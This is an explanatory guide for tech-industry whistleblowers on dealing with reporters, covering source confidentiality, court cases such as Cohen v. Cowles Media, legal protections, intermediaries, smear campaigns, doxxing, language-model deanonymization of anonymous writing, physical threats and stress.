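When a worker speaks to a reporter anonymously, at least one person besides the reporter will normally know the worker's name. The Tech Worker Handbook's *Understanding the Press* tells whistleblowers to expect reporters to share what they learn with their editors, and the Associated Press requires a manager to know who an anonymous source is. Many reporters therefore cannot agree to keep a source's name from their editor.

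### Can a worker hold a reporter to a promise?

The Handbook gives conflicting advice about how much power a source has. The Signals Network tells workers with good information that reporters "can wait and agree to your conditions", but Mitchell writes that there is "nothing holding a reporter to anything they agree to".

The law gives sources more protection than Mitchell acknowledges. The Supreme Court case *Dan Cohen v. Cowles Media Company* (1991) involved a Republican campaign worker in Minnesota. In 1982, reporters from two newspapers promised him anonymity, and he gave them court records about an opposing candidate. Editors at both papers printed his name anyway, and his employer fired him the day the stories appeared. A jury awarded him $200,000 in compensatory damages and $500,000 in punitive damages, but the Minnesota courts overturned both awards.

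The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the First Amendment did not bar his claim under promissory estoppel, a rule that lets a court enforce some promises that a person has relied on, even without a contract. The majority reasoned that a law requiring people to keep promises applies to newspapers as it does to anyone else. The dissenters objected to penalising the press for publishing true information about an election. The Minnesota Supreme Court restored the $200,000 in 1992.

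Mitchell is nonetheless right about the practical danger. Cohen lost his job at once and waited almost ten years for the money. His case shows that a reporter's promise may not be enough if editors can overrule it, so a source should ask whether the editor has also agreed. The American Journalism Review's *A Source May Hit You With Estoppel* warned journalists that even an informal assurance might lead to a lawsuit, though a written promise is much easier to prove. Lioness's glossary suggests that a betrayed source could sue for publication of private facts. That claim would be harder to win, because the newspaper could argue that the source's identity was of legitimate public interest.

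The Signals Network's advice applies best before the worker hands anything over. Until then, Dana can bargain over the publication date, how the story describes her and which details it leaves out. Once the reporter knows about the tests, Dana has little left to withhold. An embargo also doesn't stop a rival outlet from publishing the story if it gets it from someone else.

### When a court wants the name

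A reporter's promise of anonymity may not survive a court order. Lioness's glossary wrongly suggests that a publication never reveals an anonymous source to "legal officials or juries". In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court held that reporters have no constitutional right to withhold evidence from a grand jury, which decides whether to bring criminal charges.

Reporters have more protection in other proceedings. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reporter's Privilege and Government Employee Confidential Sources* (2026), most federal appeals courts recognise a limited privilege, under which judges weigh the need for the information against the harm to the press. Most states also have shield laws that let reporters protect sources to some degree, but there is no federal shield law.

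The rule that applies could depend on how Dana's employer sues. If it sues in state court over a broken NDA, the reporter could probably invoke the state's shield law. If it sues in federal court under the federal trade secrets law, the shield law probably wouldn't apply, and the reporter would have only the limited privilege.

Private litigants sometimes overcome that privilege. Yanping Chen, a scientist who was suing the government over leaks about her, demanded to know the source of Catherine Herridge's stories for Fox News. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Demand that Fox News reveal confidential source underscores need for PRESS Act*, the judge pointed out that Congress had never passed a shield law. When Herridge refused to name the source, the judge held her in contempt and set a fine of $800 a day. An appeals court upheld the order in 2025.

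Workers whose companies handle national security matters face more risk. The Justice Department reportedly subpoenaed several journalists in 2025 and 2026 to find government leakers, then withdrew the subpoenas after news organisations challenged them. In January 2026 investigators searched a Washington Post reporter's home and devices (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A federal law restricts such searches but does not ban them all. Investigators can also seek a reporter's records from a phone company, where even a newsroom that will fight for a source can't protect them. In 2006 an appeals court refused to shield New York Times reporters' phone records from a grand jury.

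### Which disclosures to the press does the law protect?

Anonymity protects a worker, but it is separate from the legal right not to lose a job. The Government Accountability Project counts more than 60 federal whistleblower laws and notes that protection often depends on whom the worker told. Many of the laws covering private companies protect reports to the government or to managers but not to newspapers.

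**Working conditions** are the main exception. The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together to improve pay or conditions, including by talking to reporters, whether or not they have a union. Warehouse workers who together describe unsafe heat to a reporter would normally be protected. The act does not cover supervisors or independent contractors, and workers can lose its protection by knowingly lying. It also wouldn't protect Dana, whose complaint is about the product.

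Workers who tell the press about financial wrongdoing have much weaker legal protection. Boeing fired two auditors after they told a Seattle newspaper about problems with its financial controls. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the appeals court held that the main whistleblower clause of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law against corporate fraud, protects reports to federal authorities, Congress or supervisors, but not to the media. The law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto notes that the court left open whether a second clause might apply. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act, which offers stronger remedies, protects only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission, so it does not cover a worker who has told only a newspaper.

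California's Silenced No More Act makes it easier for workers to discuss discrimination and harassment publicly. It applies to agreements made since the start of 2022, and employers may still keep the size of a settlement secret. The act limits what a contract can forbid, so a worker fired for speaking would need to rely on other laws against retaliation.

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, has given some protection to AI safety disclosures since January 2026. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and protects their reports of catastrophic risks to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not mention the press. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025 and still a proposal in August 2026, would cover more workers but also leaves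 out reports to journalists.

Dana's best legal protection comes from a federal consumer product safety law, which covers reports to the employer, the federal government or a state attorney general. Before the reporter contacts her company, she should report the failed tests to the Consumer Product Safety Commission under her own name and keep proof of the date. If the company fires her, she can point to a protected report, although the company may say it fired her for the leak.

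Staying anonymous can also weaken a retaliation claim, because the worker generally has to show that the employer knew about the whistleblowing. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto say that workers hoping for a government reward would similarly have to prove that they were the newspaper's source.

Even without legal protection, publicity can deter an employer from retaliating. The Signals Network quotes Devine and Maassarani's view that one aggressive call from the TV programme 60 Minutes can do more to stop retaliation than 100 hours of a top lawyer's time at $500 an hour. This is a lawyer's judgement, though, and nobody has measured the effect.

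### Going through an intermediary

Reporters can't advise their own sources on these choices. Ozoma told Hendrix that several reporters had been eager for the Handbook because they wanted something to give their sources. Intermediaries also help by preparing whistleblowers and introducing them to reporters, but each has its own interests.

Lioness pitches stories to national outlets and publishes them on its own platform. Its founder previously worked in communications for Uber and other companies, according to the Tech Worker Handbook's *Media* guide. That experience helps predict how a company will respond, but Lioness has a reason to favour going public because its work is telling stories. The Signals Network works with a coalition of news organisations that reaches more than 150 million people in six languages. Those partners naturally want stories with wide appeal. Both organisations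 recommend their own services in the Handbook.

Psst, which Amber Scorah of Lioness later co-founded, is a slower option. Workers can leave information in an encrypted "digital safe", and Psst looks for others who have reported the same problem. This could help Dana, since a second engineer with the same test results would strengthen the story and make her harder to identify. However, Psst may never find a match.

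An intermediary is also another person who knows the worker's name and could receive a subpoena. Legal privilege protects conversations with a lawyer about legal advice more strongly than a reporter can, but it usually doesn't cover conversations with a publicist. Before telling an intermediary anything sensitive, a worker should ask whether a lawyer will represent them personally, who funds the organisation, and whether it will let them withdraw before a reporter sees the evidence.

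## What reaction should a worker expect after the story appears?

A story can turn an unknown employee into a public figure within days. In February 2017, Susan Fowler, a former Uber engineer, published a blog post about sexism at the company. According to the Tech Worker Handbook's *Susan Fowler*, readers shared it about 22,000 times within days, and reporters approached her from the start. Ozoma told Hendrix that she had probably received thousands of messages in the year and a half after she spoke out, many from people in other industries.

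The Handbook's legal and security guides prepare workers for the public's reaction and the company's.

### Attacks on the worker's reputation

The legal guide in The Signals Network's *The Tech Worker Handbook* lists questions for workers, including whether they can withstand "inevitable smear campaigns" and whether they are ready for past indiscretions to become public. Mitchell writes in the handbook's security guide that some employers hire specialists to damage a worker's credibility, and that friends, former partners and relatives are common targets.

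Fowler's experience fits that warning. The Los Angeles Times' *In 'Whistleblower,' Susan Fowler reveals the toll of speaking out against Uber* (2020) relays her account that private investigators asked her friends and family for personal information. Reporters asked whether Uber's rival Lyft had paid her. She believed the investigators worked for Uber, but the Handbook offers no proof beyond her account.

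Mitchell suggests telling likely targets to be careful who they talk to. A named worker can do this just before publication: "Someone may ask you about me. You don't have to answer, but please tell me who called." An anonymous worker has a harder choice, because each warning tells another person about the disclosure. The Signals Network adds that relatives could get drawn into legal proceedings, so the worker should ask a lawyer how much to tell them.

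In the Tech Worker Handbook, The Signals Network also tells workers to expect at least one journalist to take the company's side, and advises them to avoid sounding defensive and keep attention on the information. Suppose Dana's company identifies her and says she had a poor performance review. She could reply, "The company has the test results and can publish them." If the review is real, denying it would only give reporters something else to write about.

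Retaliation may come long after the coverage has ended. Mitchell says some employers have waited many business quarters, though he names none. A delay can help the employer in court, because judges often treat a dismissal soon after a disclosure as evidence that the disclosure caused it. Workers who keep their jobs should therefore keep making dated notes of reviews, pay decisions and changes in their duties.

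Ozoma says in the legal guide that going on the record was her best protection, because an employer that uncovers an anonymous source can retaliate in private. But Siri Nelson of the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, says in The Markup's *Whistleblowing While Black* (2024) that reporting without revealing one's identity is safest. Publicity may restrain an employer, but it also lets hostile strangers search for the worker by name.

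### Abuse from strangers

Before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Anika Collier Navaroli, a senior policy official at Twitter, repeatedly warned her bosses about posts calling for violence. She left the company that March. After a congressional committee subpoenaed her in 2022, she first testified as "J. Smith", and the committee disguised her voice in the recordings it released. She revealed her identity that September. The Markup reports that strangers then sent her death and rape threats, pictures of nooses and messages threatening her family. She also gave up most of her former income.

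Lawyers who work with whistleblowers told The Markup that Black women often face a fiercer backlash. Timnit Gebru, whom Google forced out after a dispute over a research paper, also faced racist and sexist harassment. President Biden publicly thanked Frances Haugen, a white whistleblower from Facebook, and Vogue profiled her. A few cases and lawyers' impressions can't show how much of the difference is due to race, particularly as the women disclosed different things, but they are a good reason for a Black woman to arrange help before her name appears.

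In the Tech Worker Handbook's *How did you come to the decision to blow the whistle?*, Brittany Kaiser says whistleblowers must be ready to ignore what people say about them. Chris Smalls says they cannot win everybody over. This advice may help with insults, but a worker who ignores threats could miss a real danger or lose evidence the police need.

### Doxxing and how to prevent it

Doxxing means publishing someone's private details, such as a home address, so that others can harass them. KQED reports that a Pinterest engineer shared Ozoma's details with an online group known for doxxing. Her photo, full name, phone number and email address spread across Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and 4chan. Constantine Cannon's *2021 Whistleblower of the Year Candidate* states that this happened while she still worked at Pinterest, before she went public. Workers who have complained only internally may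 therefore need to protect their personal details too.

Lioness advises workers to remove identifying or damaging material from their social media accounts, and to ask close family and friends to do the same. The Tech Worker Handbook cites Smalls as someone who did this before seeking support online. But he seems to have been reacting to an attack, since he said he took down pictures from a club "once I found out they were trying to smear me."

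Anyone who expects a lawsuit should download a copy of their account before hiding old posts, and should not delete them. Even a harmless holiday photo could matter if the worker later claims the employer's treatment caused severe distress.

Lioness also recommends strong passwords and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from an app. These make it harder for an attacker to break into an email account and read messages to a lawyer. Lioness says weak log-ins are the most common route to doxxing, but cites no evidence.

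Doxxers can get much of what they want without a password. TechSpot explains that people-search sites sell or display profiles built from public records, commercial data and social media. Changing a password will not remove a home address from these sites. The law professor Danielle Citron points out in ProPublica's *Inside the Left’s Online Efforts to Out White Supremacists* that an address or phone number may already be in the telephone directory. Ozoma's details came from a colleague. No one has shown which route doxxers use most often.

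Consumer Reports' *Data Defense* tested seven paid services that ask people-search sites to remove people's details. It used 32 volunteers and checked 13 sites after one week, one month and four months. The services made removal requests for 28 volunteers, and the researchers made them for the other four. The researchers had first found 332 instances of the 28 volunteers' personal information, according to *People-Search Site Removal Services Largely Ineffective* (Schneier, 2024).

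Every volunteer's information was still on at least one site at each check. Consumer Reports gives success rates of 68% for Optery, the best service, and 65% for EasyOptOuts, which cost $19.99 a year according to The Record. The volunteers started with about 12 listings each, so a 68% success rate would leave about four, and a harasser needs only one with the right address.

Manual requests removed slightly more information and worked faster, but only four people were in that group. Optery objects that trained privacy professionals made those requests, so ordinary users might do worse. Yael Grauer, who ran the study, told Marketplace (*Do paid data removal services pay off*, 2024) that her team had not given the services all the information they asked for, which may have lowered their scores.

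The test also doesn't show how long removal lasts. A person who worked on the *Consumer Reports* study said on a privacy forum that the team didn't look for new profiles after the first removals, partly because it lacked time and money. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *So you’ve been targeted by a famous person* warns that data brokers regularly put information back. A worker should start months before publication, send manual removal requests to the sites that show a current address, and check those sites again just before the story runs. Library Freedom Project's *Preventative Measures Against Doxxing* (2026) also recommends setting up a Google alert, which can reveal new pages that mention the worker's name.

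### Can software identify the writer of an unsigned memo?

Removing a name from a memo protects its writer less than it did in 2021. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) used language models to identify people behind pseudonymous accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. Their method extracts identifying details, searches for people who match, and has a model compare the best candidates. With internet access, it identified people with high precision and did work that would take a human investigator hours.

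An employer may find it easier to identify an anonymous worker because it often has a short list of suspects. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), researchers gave language models a small amount of scientific text and a few possible authors. The models picked the right author 42% of the time, compared with 11% for human researchers.

That experiment did not include workplace memos. An employer might do better because it has years of each suspect's emails for comparison, or worse because colleagues pick up the same jargon. At 42%, the model would name the wrong person more often than the right one. That is poor proof, but a company could use the result to decide whose access logs to search, and an innocent colleague could come under suspicion.

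Posting an unsigned memo for colleagues is therefore risky for someone in Glasson's position. Giving the facts to a reporter who agrees not to quote the worker's text is safer. If the memo has to circulate, the writer should keep it short and leave out personal anecdotes and favourite phrases. Asking a chatbot to rewrite it may disguise the style, but the revealing facts would remain and the chatbot's operator might keep a copy.

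### Neely's plan for physical threats

Dee Neely, who spent more than 28 years with the US Secret Service, wrote the Handbook's plan for threats to a whistleblower's safety. Neely says the plan runs from the worst cases down to situations that won't cause injury, and it gives a response for each. The grouping doesn't strictly follow that order, since bomb threats and online bullying both appear under *Verbal/Electronic Threats*. Stalking and uninvited journalists are under *Threats of Disruptive Behavior or Disorderly Conduct*, and threatening mail is under *Threats of Physical Harm*. The table lists some of the main situations roughly in order of danger.

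| Situation | Neely's advice |
|---|---|
| Bomb threat by phone | Keep the caller talking and note the number, voice and background sounds. Leave, and don't search for the device. |
| Stalking | Tell people you trust, vary your routes and avoid travelling alone. Photograph the stalker if it is safe, and call the police if you feel in immediate danger. |
| Threatening letter | Photograph the envelope and contents. Tell security or the police, and the Postal Inspection Service. |
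| Threatening email or post | Don't reply, delete it or block the sender. Save a copy and tell your manager, then IT. Call security or the police if the danger is immediate. |
| Published personal details | Tell IT, the privacy officer and the security clearance department. If you have left the job, tell the police. |
| Bullying on a personal account | Save screenshots, block the sender and report the account. |
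| Uninvited journalist | Stay polite, assume a camera is running, and decline or walk away. |

Neely's advice to save evidence and call the police in an emergency is sound, but telling a manager makes more sense in a government office than at a technology company in dispute with the worker. The references to an "agency" and a security clearance department suggest that the advice is modeled on the public sector, and few tech workers have a clearance department.

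On the page that introduces Neely's plan, Mitchell warns that a complaint to management can lead the company's investigators to investigate the worker. The risk is even greater for an anonymous source like Dana, who would identify herself by telling her manager that she is receiving threats because of the robot story.

Ozoma's case shows that an employer may act but still fail the worker. She says Pinterest fired the engineer a week after he shared her details, but she called the company's response "dangerously inadequate", according to The Hill's *2 black women allege racial discrimination at Pinterest after leaving company*. Harvard's *Reactive Practices* says even a willing organisation can do little to stop a large group of online harassers, though it can publicly support the person targeted and try to keep the abuse from moving offline.

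Some threats arise in the workplace. Bunny Greenhouse, a civilian official at the US Army Corps of Engineers, challenged a $7 billion contract in 2003 and later filed a whistleblower suit. The Markup reports that someone then set a trip wire near her workspace, and that her fall led to a knee replacement.

A named worker who receives a threat at work should call the police or building security, then report it to the employer in writing, ideally through a lawyer, so that there is proof of what the employer knew. The report should describe only the threat, and the worker shouldn't hand a personal phone to the company's IT department. IT staff usually can't trace a message sent through a social network, because the network holds the data. An anonymous worker should ask a lawyer before telling anyone at the company, unless someone is in immediate danger.

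The Library Freedom Project warns that harassers sometimes message a target's supervisors. Its *Online Harassment and Doxxing Emergency Protocols* (2025) lists a surge in notifications, friend requests and profile views as an early sign of a harassment campaign. A worker who notices such a surge can ask a friend to monitor their accounts and save any threats.

### Stress and mental health

Mitchell recommends "box breathing", which usually means breathing in, holding, breathing out and holding again for equal counts. He also describes a "333" exercise, in which a person looks at three things, listens to three sounds, then moves three parts of the body. He offers these partly because stressed people make mistakes with their technology. The exercises may calm someone before a difficult call, but they are unlikely to treat months of anxiety or trauma.

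The Signals Network asks workers to consider possible trauma and any medical condition that stress could worsen. Devine warns in the same guide that "the fatal word is isolation" and that losing one's family is the worst form of it. Smalls says he had no good support system at first and had to build one.

Research supports their emphasis on other people. Sachs, a psychologist writing about online harassment, says social support is a major source of protection after potentially traumatic events. That finding doesn't come from whistleblowers, who may be unable to discuss their cases freely. A worker can partly solve this by finding a therapist before going public and asking a lawyer what is safe to discuss. The Signals Network also offers whistleblowers psychological support.

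### What changed after the disclosures

In the Tech Worker Handbook, Lioness lists several results of whistleblowing, but the evidence that a disclosure caused them varies. It is among the clearest for Glasson, who worked with a Washington state senator on a 2020 law that gave women a year, instead of six months, to file a pregnancy discrimination complaint. Ozoma played an equally direct part in California's Silenced No More Act. She told Hendrix that Expensify and Twilio had agreed to apply the act's protections to their staff worldwide, while Apple had refused.

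Fowler's post led to a three-month investigation of Uber by Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, who recommended an overhaul of its HR practices. Nobody can say whether investors would have removed Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, without her post, because the company was already facing several other scandals, which Lioness acknowledges.

The list also links Christopher Wylie's disclosures about Cambridge Analytica to Facebook's $5 billion privacy fine. Lioness presents the fine as a result of Congress demanding testimony from Mark Zuckerberg. But the Federal Trade Commission had confirmed its investigation in March 2018, before he testified in April. The news stories based on Wylie's documents are a more plausible trigger than the hearing.

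Another entry is a resolution that shareholders filed after Google fired Gebru. It asked Google's parent company to review how it protected whistleblowers, but filing it didn't in itself change any policy. Users of X, formerly Twitter, can now report the kind of coded incitement Navaroli had warned about, but The Markup doesn't show that her testimony brought about the change.

The list contains only successes, so a worker can't use it to judge how likely success is. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, argues that victories for tech worker activism have become rarer, partly because companies retaliate more and sign contracts that worker pressure cannot cancel. The Signals Network asks workers whether they would be all right if their disclosure changed nothing. Devine answers that some people speak out simply so they can live with themselves.
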